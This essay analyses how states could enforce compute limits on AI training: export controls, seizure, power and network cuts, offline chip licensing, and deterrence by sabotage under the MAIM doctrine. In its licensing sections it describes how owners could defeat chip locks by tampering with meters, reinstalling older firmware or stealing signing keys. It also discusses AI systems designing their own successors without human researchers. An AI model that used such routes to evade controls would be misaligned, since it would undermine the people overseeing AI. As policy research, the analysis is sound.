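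The lack of a clear signal is a serious problem when judging what a model can do. It is less serious for a building full of undeclared chips, because inspectors can photograph and count them. But if a government denied inspectors entry, its rivals could only estimate the probability that the chips were there, and would have to decide among themselves whether it was high enough to act on. The forecasters replied that Plan A would still improve on the present situation, and that they would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a governing council, but its initial members are the United States and China, so if one accused the other, the accused would sit on the council considering the case.

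## Shutting a site down without force

An enforcer that knows what is in a building still has to stop the chips from working. Its peaceful options depend on how far along the project is, because most existing controls on AI hardware apply when somebody makes, sells or ships a chip. A covert facility that is already training a model is past all of those points. The table compares seven tools over the life of a project. A dash means the tool has nothing to act on at that stage.

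| Tool | Chip manufacture | Shipment | Construction | Operation | Training finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Deny the factory machines and parts | Block the sale | Block chips not yet delivered | Block only replacements and upgrades | Might restrict sending the weights abroad |
| Court order and seizure | Close an illegal factory | Seize the cargo | Stop the building work | Stop the run and remove the chips | Remove the chips, but not copies of the model |
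| Cutting the site's power | – | – | Refuse a connection | Stop the run, unless the site has its own supply | Stop the model running there |
| Cutting the site's network | – | – | Refuse a connection | Stop a dispersed run, but not one in a single building | Slow the copying of weights still inside |
| Refusing parts and service | – | – | Delay the start | Wear the site down over years | Wear the site down over years |
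| Sanctions | Cut off the chipmaker's suppliers and banks | Punish resellers and carriers | Punish builders and lenders | Put pressure on the owner or host state | Punish the owner or host state |
| Offline licensing | Install the lock | Make diverted chips useless | Make undeclared chips useless | Stop the chips when their licences run out | Stop the model on locked chips only |

Export controls are strongest before the chips are installed. A government can refuse a chip factory the machines and memory it needs, or refuse a licence to export the finished chips. Builders usually install the chips last, so a control imposed during construction can still leave the owner without chips, unless the owner has a stockpile. After installation, the controls affect only replacements and upgrades. American rules also forbid anyone to use or service a chip they know was exported illegally. The owner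 of a covert facility would probably ignore that rule, but it could give a court grounds to seize the chips.

Export controls could in principle cover the finished model too. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have created a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. Model weights are also much easier to smuggle than servers.

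### When the operator obeys an order

A government can stop a company that obeys orders by sending it a letter. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company disabled both models for every customer to ensure it complied, although it disagreed with the order and the letter gave no details of the security concern. It cut off all customers because it could not reliably screen users by nationality, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*.

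The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence for something. The department did not need a court's approval to send it. S&P Global reports that the under secretary in charge of export controls told lawmakers the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risks.

The legal basis was doubtful. *Harvard Law Review* points out that export rules cover the release of technology, but someone using a model over the internet sees only its answers, not its weights or code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised the same objection, but Anthropic had already complied.

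The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the Commerce Secretary wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

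This is good evidence that a government can quickly stop a company with customers, offices and employees under its jurisdiction, even on uncertain legal grounds. It is much weaker evidence about closing a training site. The order concerned access to finished models, so Anthropic kept its weights and computing capacity and could begin restoring access the day after the controls ended. A covert facility may have no customers to disconnect, and its owner has already decided to break the rules.

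### Entering the building and taking the chips

If the operator ignores an order, the host government can send in the police. With a warrant, they could enter within hours, switch off the machines and remove the chips. Seizure is the only tool in the table that both stops the current training run and takes away the hardware for the next one. Authorities can also use it earlier, against cargo in a port or a building under construction.

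A court can act against a site only if its owner has broken a law. No country appears to have a general cap on training compute, so a company that secretly trained a very large model on lawfully bought chips might have committed no offence. Prosecutors could still act if the owner had smuggled the chips, evaded taxes or built the site without permission. American export law, for example, lets officers search for and seize illegally exported goods. But an owner who wanted to avoid attention would have good reason not to commit any of these offences.

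The new AI laws mostly regulate developers and their products. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, ask the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. National authorities in the EU can enter business premises when they investigate products, including AI systems on the market. But the act largely exempts research and development before a model's release, and it excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes. A secret training run could fall under either exemption. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state can fine those that don't.

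None of these laws appears to give an AI regulator the power to close a training site because it used too much compute. Building inspectors, fire services and environmental agencies can close buildings, but for other reasons. Each member state of a compute treaty would therefore need domestic laws that make undeclared clusters illegal and specify who may enter them.

Closing a site also takes more than one visit, since an owner could switch the chips back on after the police leave. Under the strictest draft treaty, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, operators must power off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify, and inspectors keep checking that the chips stay off. Removing the chips would be simpler where the law allows it.

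### Cutting the power

A grid operator can stop a site without entering it. Texas has come closest to trying this on a large scale, although its concern was electricity and water supplies, not AI training. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres applying to connect to the state's main grid. The state would refuse a connection to any project that did not meet its requirements, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

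The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), acted on the same day. It told the state's utility commission that it had stopped approving new data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to draw power (ERCOT, 2026). The operators of seventeen sites, with a combined peak demand of 6,608 MW, had completed every other step and expected approval by the end of the year.

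The pause left several ways to get power. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists three groups of sites that the pause did not cover: those already approved to connect, those that generate their own power, and those in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. Sites outside the grid could be in any of about 50 counties, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). ERCOT also let sites between 25 and 75 MW continue to connect. At the power use assumed earlier, a 74 MW site could hold about 74,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 39 days.

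Lawyers noticed the gaps at once. The day after the governor's letter, a law firm's note, Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), advised developers in a hurry to consider options that did not involve ERCOT. The advice was lawful and meant for law-abiding companies, but the operator of a covert site could follow it just as easily.

A second pause, on environmental permits, began in September. Campaigners noticed in October that some construction permits for data centres were still going through. High Plains Public Radio's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that the state's environmental agency then suspended those permits, shut down its whole electronic filing system and asked for applications on paper. The agency resumed issuing permits in mid-November. As of 28 November there was no public sign that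 ERCOT had lifted the grid pause, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

ERCOT told regulators that 93% of 465 projects had answered its questions about their effects on local communities. All of these projects had identified themselves because they wanted a grid connection, which the state could withhold. A covert facility with its own generators would not have applied for one.

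Disconnecting a site that is already running requires equipment and legal authority. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, a 2025 law, requires utilities to have a way to cut the demand of most new customers on the high-voltage network, with any necessary equipment in place before those customers connect. The law provides for such cuts only during "firm load shed", when the grid operator has to cut customers off to keep the system from failing. Texas would therefore need another law to use the equipment against someone who broke a compute limit.

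Disconnection may not stop the computing if a data centre has backup generators. Under the same law, ERCOT can tell large customers with enough backup generation to either use it or reduce their demand in an emergency. A data centre can comply by starting its generators, and its chips can keep running.

Generators need fuel, which the enforcer can block. A 100 MW site burns about 600,000 litres of diesel a day, at roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour. That is 20 tanker loads, which police could stop at the gate. A 1 MW site is harder to cut off because it needs only one tanker every five days and could store enough fuel for a month-long run in a few large tanks. If the site burns gas, the enforcer has to close the pipeline as well.

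### Cutting the network and refusing repairs

Telecom companies can disconnect a building in minutes if their government orders it. This would not stop a training run inside a single data centre, because the chips communicate over local cables and the training text is small enough to bring in on a few hard drives. Disconnection would hinder staff who control the machines remotely and slow the copying of finished weights to another site.

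A training run spread across several sites is more vulnerable than one at a single site, because it depends on outside connections. But the enforcer would have to find the sites first, and cutting off one may not stop the rest. Satellite links could also replace a severed cable.

Manufacturers and server assemblers can refuse to supply parts, repairs or software support, by choice or because a government tells them to. A refusal, such as Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed, takes effect immediately but damages the site slowly. Suppose every interruption in Meta's Llama 3 training run had destroyed a chip. At that rate, a site with no spares would lose about 1.4% of its chips during a 29-day run and 13% during a 9.5-month run. It would take nearly four years to lose half.

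Refusing to supply replacement parts could limit a covert project that lasts a decade, like the one in *AI 2040*, but it is far too slow to stop a single training run. One fault can disable a whole server, and a broken transformer or pump can shut down a larger part of the building. However, technicians can combine working parts from several broken servers, and an owner who expects a boycott can buy spares in advance.

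### Chips that need a licence to keep running

An enforcer could stop chips without reaching the building if they needed regular permission to work. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a simple design for this, known as offline licensing. It relies on firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, has its own number and allows a fixed amount of use. Petrie measures use in clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's operations, because every chip can count them and the regulator only needs to switch chips on or off. The regulator signs each licence with a private key so that the chip can check that it is genuine. The procedure is:

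1. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware and that the version is recent enough to include the licence system.
2. It looks for a licence with a valid signature, the right chip identity and a higher number than any licence it has used before.
3. If there is no such licence, it returns an error and does no computing.
4. If there is one, it permanently records the number, so that nobody can use the same licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
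5. The meter counts down while the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

The chip never has to connect to the internet, because its owner can deliver the file by any means. Unlike a location check, the design also works on a chip that stays offline, because the chip's permission will still run out.

How quickly a regulator can stop a cluster by refusing to renew its licence depends on the size of the licence. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Refusing renewal would therefore stop a cluster of 1,000 H100s well before the 29 days it needs to reach a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. But 100,000 H100s reach that limit in seven hours, and could perform 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the week. Enforcing a low training limit therefore requires either much shorter licences for large clusters or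 a check on what the chips are doing before the regulator issues a licence.

Short-lived licences may be hard to provide on existing chips. The safest place to record a used licence is a set of tiny fuses that the chip can burn but nobody can restore, and Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 and each licence used one, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover a working life of five years. As an alternative, he suggests that the chip generate a new random request each time it starts, for the regulator to sign. This needs no permanent record but makes the system more complicated.

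An owner could also save up licences before starting a forbidden run. To prevent this, the regulator could issue new licences only after receiving signed proof from each chip that it had used its old ones. An owner might instead tamper with the meter or the mechanism that stops the chip. Petrie expects physical attacks to need expensive equipment and to be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, but he accepts that a version based only on firmware is not fully secure. Stealing the regulator's private key would be worse, because the thief could write licences for every chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators to reduce this risk.

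### Why the lock has to be there before the sale

Petrie's design could in principle work on chips that companies have already sold, since an owner can update the firmware. A government could order owners to install the update, or make it a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. That might work at declared sites, but the owner of a covert facility would not install it.

The manufacturer has to load the licence system onto those chips before they leave the factory. It also has to set them to reject older firmware. Otherwise, an owner could reinstall a genuine earlier version without the lock. Any version with a serious flaw causes a similar problem, since an owner who has it can refuse every update that would fix it.

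Scher and Thiergart also describe controlling older chips by attaching a secure processor to each one, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. But someone has to attach the device, so this method also requires access to the site.

No AI chip appears to have shipped with a compulsory offline licence by December 2026. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a robust firmware version would take roughly six months to develop. Nvidia's documents suggest the H100 already has the main security features this would need, but they don't list the amount of protected memory left for recording licences. The bigger obstacles are probably commercial and political. Few buyers would choose a chip that a foreign government could turn off if they could get a similar one without the lock. In July 2025, China's internet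 regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in a chip it sold in China.

Researchers are also divided on the idea. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include some form of kill switch and three include offline licensing. Even if governments required a lock tomorrow, the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that already exist would lack it unless their owners agreed to an update.

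### After the weights have left the building

Closing the site does not remove the model if somebody has already copied its weights elsewhere. The weights of DeepSeek-V3 take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each and fit on a single portable drive. Two ordinary servers, with sixteen H100s and 1,280 gigabytes of GPU memory between them, could run a copy in a small room, even if training the model took a large, conspicuous building. Sixteen H100s is just within the cluster limit in the strictest draft treaty.

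Seizure would still do some good, because the owner would lose the chips needed to train a successor and to run thousands of copies at once. Offline licensing would also stop the model from running on any locked chip without a licence, though not on older hardware. The enforcer would now be looking for a file, and heat, power use and chip counts would not help much in finding it.

### When a government runs or shelters the site

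A company that defies its own government is unlikely to keep a known site open for long if the law allows the government to act. But if the government runs or protects the site, its police, courts, grid operators and telecom companies will not close it for outsiders. Other countries can still withhold chips and parts, impose sanctions, and refuse licences for any chips that need them.

Sanctions can come into force in a day but usually take years to change a government's behaviour, if they change it at all. The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006. Iran still finished its plant at Fordow and began enriching uranium there about five years later. In 2015 it agreed to stop enrichment at Fordow in exchange for relief from sanctions, which suggests that they had some effect. A training run takes months, so sanctions imposed after it starts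 would usually work too slowly to stop it. They would be more useful as a threat made in advance, or to make a government surrender its chips after a run.

Sanctions would work better against some host countries than others. A small country that shelters a foreign company's data centre for the tax revenue may give way when its banks lose access to dollars. A major power that expects the model to give it a lasting military advantage has much more reason to endure them, and it can retaliate. China threatened countermeasures in response to the American chip rule of November 2026, which was a far milder step.

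American sanctions can restrict access to computing as well as money. *Harvard Law Review* notes that sanctions against Russia already cover some cloud services, so the US government could stop American companies from renting computing power to a sanctioned laboratory. However, the main sanctions law exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model and its answers, so it would be a less reliable basis for stopping the spread of a finished model.

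Offline licensing is the only remaining tool that could stop a state's chips within days, and its success depends on who signs the licences. If the United States and China could each sign alone, either could license its own covert facility. If both had to sign, each could shut down the other's entire AI industry during an unrelated dispute. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from a fraction of several regulators, such as two-thirds. This would avoid both problems, but only if enough of the other regulators were independent of both countries.

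A state could also make its own chips without the lock. An American licence system would not apply to Huawei, China's main supplier, unless China agreed to adopt the same controls. A state with its own chips, power stations and spare parts could finish a training run before peaceful pressure from abroad had much effect.

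## Deterrence by threat of sabotage or attack

A state with its own chips and power stations could outlast a boycott, but it might never start a forbidden AI project if it expected other states to sabotage or attack the project. Several writers want to enforce limits on AI through this kind of deterrence, which discourages an action by making its expected consequences worse. Deterrence has worked best when nobody had to carry out the threat.

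### An agreed ban backed by force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known proposal of this kind in an article for *Time* in March 2023. He expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if it is built under present conditions. He therefore wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips and all large training runs, including those of their own militaries. Governments would also set a ceiling on training compute and lower it as algorithms improved, track every chip sold, and quickly make agreements to stop the work from moving abroad.

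Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a violation of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that made large training runs less likely. This conclusion is reasonable if one such run could end human life, but few people who doubt that premise would accept it. Yudkowsky asked governments not to frame any of this as a conflict between national interests, and his ban would also bind the states that enforced it.

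The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI sets out a procedure based on a similar idea. Except in an emergency, members would try diplomacy and sanctions first. As a last resort, they could disable or destroy the AI hardware by cyberattack or military force. They could also take these measures against states that had never joined. Members would agree in advance not to treat a measured action of this kind as aggression, to keep one attack from setting off a war among them.

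### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states will threaten each other's AI projects even if they have agreed on nothing. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Their argument has four steps:

1. One state might gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It could then develop new weapons fast enough to overpower every rival, perhaps even rivals with nuclear weapons. If it lost control of the AI, the rivals would be in danger anyway.
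2. The rivals will see this coming. They can't rely on promises from a state that nobody could restrain afterwards, so they will want to disable the project first.
3. They are able to do so, because frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings that are hard to put underground.
4. A state that expects sabotage will not make an open bid for dominance.

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives the most priority to deterring an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its own successors without human researchers.

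A worried rival would escalate in stages, starting with espionage, then moving to covert sabotage and then to open cyberattacks. It might finally attack the data centres physically. Beyond physical attacks, it could widen hostilities to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. Escalating gradually gives the target several chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder step is enough.

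Sabotage could also start a war by mistake, so they propose measures to make the ladder more stable:

- States explain which projects they would attack and how they would escalate.
- They maintain the ability to carry out the threat, mainly through cyberattack.
- They build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- They avoid fortifying data centres in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance.
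- They let each other verify what data centres are doing, so that nobody attacks one that only runs a consumer service.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a treaty would hold without a threat of force, because armed forces want the capabilities the treaty would forbid and each side would suspect the other of developing them in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that a minimal form of MAIM needs no new treaty, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They expect the threat to come first and give states a reason to accept inspections.

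Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the original argument for MAIM blurs prediction and recommendation. A reply from MAIM's side, posted under their article, concedes that the argument could have been clearer. It predicts that states will be tempted to sabotage dangerous projects, and recommends that they keep their own projects vulnerable even as technology makes this less necessary.

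### Enforcing a rule or stopping a rival

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a state attacks to uphold a limit that it also obeys, whereas under MAIM it may attack because it is losing a race, even if its rival has broken no agreement. An enforcer of a compute limit has to show that a site holds too many chips, while a state practising MAIM has to judge what its rival's software can do or will soon be able to do.

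In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who later helped write the draft treaty, tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The middle column of the table summarises his assessment, and the last column applies his conditions to an agreed compute limit.

| Condition | MAIM | Agreed compute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the line | Doubtful, since ordinary progress leads gradually to automated research | Yes, as long as dangerous models need more compute than the limit allows |
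| The enforcer can monitor the line | Poorly | Fairly well for large undisguised sites, poorly for small or hidden ones |
| The enforcer can state the line clearly | Not yet | Yes, as a number of chips or operations |
| The enforcer can carry out the threat | It can cause delay, but perhaps not failure | The same, and only if it can find the site |
| The enforcer is willing to carry out the threat | Uncertain for open attacks | Uncertain, though a prior agreement may help |
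| The threatened cost exceeds the gain | Questionable when the prize may be world dominance | Questionable if the violator expects the same prize |
| The other side responds to costs and gains | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The main advantage of a compute limit is that it sets a clear line. In an essay that MIRI publishes as the author's own view, Abecassis recommends moving the line back from automated research to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Enforcers could then act before a dangerous model existed, but the world would wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

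Some analysts in Washington are thinking about stopping China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI) even without an agreed limit. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, considers how AGI, defined as AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks, might change the rivalry between the United States and China. Among other recommendations, Stokes suggests that officials run a simulated crisis exercise to work out "when and how" Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI.

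The executive summary recommends studying intervention, and its other recommendations include opening diplomatic channels with China on AI. Some coverage nevertheless presented this exercise as a plan of attack. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, claims that the think tank suggested strikes to prevent China from reaching AGI first. Such coverage had some basis, since Stokes said at an online event the week after publication that American agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify action against Chinese data centres.

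Stokes also writes in the executive summary that a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, which could sometimes prove unworkable. If he is right, a rival would have more time to respond and less reason to attack on the first alarming report.

### Data centres within reach

Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to be remote to limit the deaths from an attack. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* also places new data centres where the other side can reach them. If either government expelled the inspectors and used its declared chips for forbidden work, the other could disable those chips before the work had gone far.

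This would matter because most of the chips would be legal. On the scenario's figures, a government that openly seized even a tenth of the legal stock would have 40 times the computing power of the hidden project.

The owner of a covert facility would build it somewhere harder to reach. Other states could still threaten to destroy the host's declared data centres if they discovered a covert one. However, carrying out the threat would punish the host without stopping the hidden training run, and a mistaken accusation could lead to the destruction of chips belonging to a host that had broken no rules.

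Data centres within reach of attack would also be exposed in conflicts unrelated to AI. If two rival countries' chips were both vulnerable, whichever country attacked first might keep its own chips while the other lost most of its capacity. The arrangement would be safer if each side could still disable the other's data centres after suffering a surprise attack.

### Seeing the danger in time

A state can punish only what it can detect. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to how close a rival is to superintelligence, because better algorithms can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors.

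Arnold describes two errors the United States could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new method that lets China reach superintelligence without unusual construction. Monitoring can also create problems, since a spy who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal its secrets, and the rival has good reason to spread false information.

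Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also point out that they propose verification themselves. This is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates the fear, but it doesn't settle Arnold's main doubt, which is whether governments could tell a dangerous project from a harmless one in time.

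Abecassis also argues that the plan for inspections is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could instead threaten targets that are easier to see, such as assets unrelated to AI, but this would amount to blackmail, and he knows of no precedent for it. Hendrycks and Khoja would have states begin with ordinary espionage and add formal verification later, so their answer to the circularity depends on how much spies can learn.

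Abecassis worries that an intelligence recursion could happen too quickly for anyone to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Nobody has observed such a process, so the projections are weak evidence for either side.

A compute limit makes the timing of a violation more predictable. Even a very large site would have to train for months to break the loosest proposed limit. Under a limit on cluster size, the site is illegal as soon as its owner connects the chips. The warning time is much shorter for a small site under a strict limit.

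The two sides also disagree about how precise the red line has to be. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI has no equivalent of a nuclear launch, so a state could approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. American generals have said that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds that Russia can't be sure which aircraft or drones a NATO country would shoot down, yet the uncertainty restrains it.

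Both examples, though, involve a distinct event that everyone can recognize, such as a blackout or an aircraft crossing a border, whereas a somewhat better programming model is routine. Hendrycks and Khoja propose ongoing talks about specific developments to reduce the ambiguity. If the talks fail, they would use early, mild sabotage to signal that a line has been crossed.

### What sabotage can delay

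The best-known attempt to delay a weapons-related programme by covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a malicious computer program that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Abecassis notes that it probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Iran replaced damaged machines and kept enriching uranium. American officials reportedly thought the operation had delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years, but some outside experts thought the effect was much smaller.

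If sabotage destroyed 11% of a covert facility's chips and training could continue on the rest, a 9.5-month run would take 10.7 months and a 29-day run less than 33 days. The owner would also have to stop and find out what was wrong, which might cause more delay than the lost hardware. But Abecassis expects developers to notice interference with a training run, since they track the model's performance closely, and they could go back to a copy of the model saved before the damage.

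In the war games he has seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both projects without stopping either, even when players used cyberattacks or physical strikes. He admits the sample is limited, and players in a game may not behave like governments.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made a related objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), published by the American research organisation RAND. Mazarr summarises it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* as the claim that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are much easier to disrupt than this implies, because these projects depend on a few very large data centres and on fragile supply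 chains. They add that protecting a project against every kind of attack would take time and money that its owner needs for research.

This answer is more convincing for today's largest projects than for dispersed ones. A treaty enforcer has an easier task than a state trying to cripple a rival's whole AI industry, because it needs to disable only the illegal site. But if the training run is distributed, the enforcer could have to disable hundreds of sites.

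Even an attack that is certain to succeed might not deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state which stops its project voluntarily loses the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. A simple calculation shows when this is true. Suppose that the state gains G if the project succeeds, and loses K, the money it has spent, if others stop it. Trying is a bad bet only if:

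chance that others stop the project > G / (G + K)

If the gain is ten times the loss, the chance of incurring the loss has to be above 91% to deter a covert project. If the gain is 100 times the loss, the chance has to be above 99%, which few enforcers could promise against a hidden site. A larger punishment lowers this threshold. If the total loss equals the gain, the chance only has to be above 50%. Abecassis also concludes that MAIM would probably have to threaten more than the AI project, but warns that such threats are more likely to lead to a wider war.

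Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be worthwhile even if a rival is determined to continue. The rival would have to spend resources on protection, and might choose slower and less risky research methods. If it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, it would also reveal its intentions. These effects would help, but under a compute treaty the violation would continue in the meantime.

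### Whether the threat is believable

The threat of retaliation can deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States declared in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to consider that possibility before attacking an American data centre, especially with missiles. Its leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war. American leaders might dismiss a Chinese threat, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

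Governments treat a large training run as normal business and a missile attack on a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials understand what superintelligence could do. They compare the shift to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also think the early steps of the escalation ladder can show that a state is serious before it has to risk a war. This works only if the state is willing to take the later steps, and its rival will be trying to guess whether it is.

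Delaney roughly estimates the chance that each step of the argument holds, taking the United States as the leader and China as the state that feels threatened. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three steps hold is therefore about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that a strategy can be unlikely to work even when each step it depends on is likely.

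A threat of sabotage or attack would be more credible against a small country without nuclear weapons or powerful allies, which is also the kind of country most likely to give in to sanctions. Force would add the most leverage against a major power that could ignore sanctions, but attacking a major power is the most dangerous option.

### Attacking first and striking back

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. Neither can gain by starting a nuclear war, so both can wait. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses this logic, since it relies on attacking before a rival finishes its AI project. A state that finished early might be able to prevent any attack, which gives each state a reason to race and its rival a reason to attack sooner.

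Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, because its purpose is to disable a project. It can therefore work even if the attacker's own forces would not survive a counterattack and even if nobody can tell who the attacker was. This answers several of Wildeford and Delaney's objections. But a state whose data centre has exploded will still try to identify the attacker and may blame the wrong country.

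Arnold describes how the fear could feed on itself. Each government knows that its rival might attack if it seems close to superintelligence, so each is tempted to attack first. Rehman and colleagues warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." The temptation becomes clearer if one writes down what a cautious government would compare. An attack looks worthwhile when:

chance the suspicion is right × chance the attack works × harm prevented > cost of attacking

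If the harm is five times the cost and the attack works 80% of the time, the government should be at least 25% sure of its target before attacking. If it believes the harm is 100 times the cost, 1.25% is enough. Satellite images alone provided almost that much confidence in the earlier example of 10,000 buildings, where almost none of the buildings on the list held a covert training facility. A government that believed superintelligence would end its existence could therefore justify attacks even if nearly all of them hit the wrong buildings.

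Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rational states would face this pressure anyway, and that clear lines, gradual steps and verification would lower it. This reply is partly convincing for an agreed compute limit, because inspections could make suspicions more likely to be right and states would know from a signed rule what to avoid. But if a state refused inspection, its rivals would still have to guess whether it was complying, and some might act on suspicion alone.

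Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, rather than in a sudden leap, so no single moment would give one country complete control. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, keep up in AI research, and make its society better able to withstand accidents and attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, both to discourage conflict and to protect the industry's progress.

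This approach would reduce the incentive to attack first, but it conflicts with enforcing a compute limit. Mazarr's measures include hiding, dispersing and fortifying parts of the AI industry, which would make illegal training harder to find and stop. A treaty could partly reconcile the two by protecting declared sites from attack while keeping them open to inspectors. It could not offer the same protection to undeclared sites without giving up the threat of sabotage or attack against them.

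### When international law permits force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A government that threatened to bomb any covert facility might therefore violate the Charter before it launched anything. The Charter's two main exceptions are self-defense against an armed attack and force authorized by the Security Council.

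- The Security Council can authorise force if it finds a threat to international peace. This takes nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China are both permanent members, so either could block action against itself or a country it was protecting.
- Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" against a member state. The response has to be necessary and proportionate, and the state has to report it to the Security Council.

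Training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Many lawyers accept that a state may defend itself against an attack that is about to happen, but the traditional test requires an overwhelming need that leaves no time for other means. The risk that a model might give a rival dominance in a year or two would probably not meet that test. The case for self-defense would be stronger with good evidence that the rival was about to use the model in an attack.

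Israel made a similar argument in 1981, when it bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq and claimed self-defence. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter. So when Hendrycks and Khoja claim that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could be considered an act of war, they are better read as predicting future attitudes than as describing existing law.

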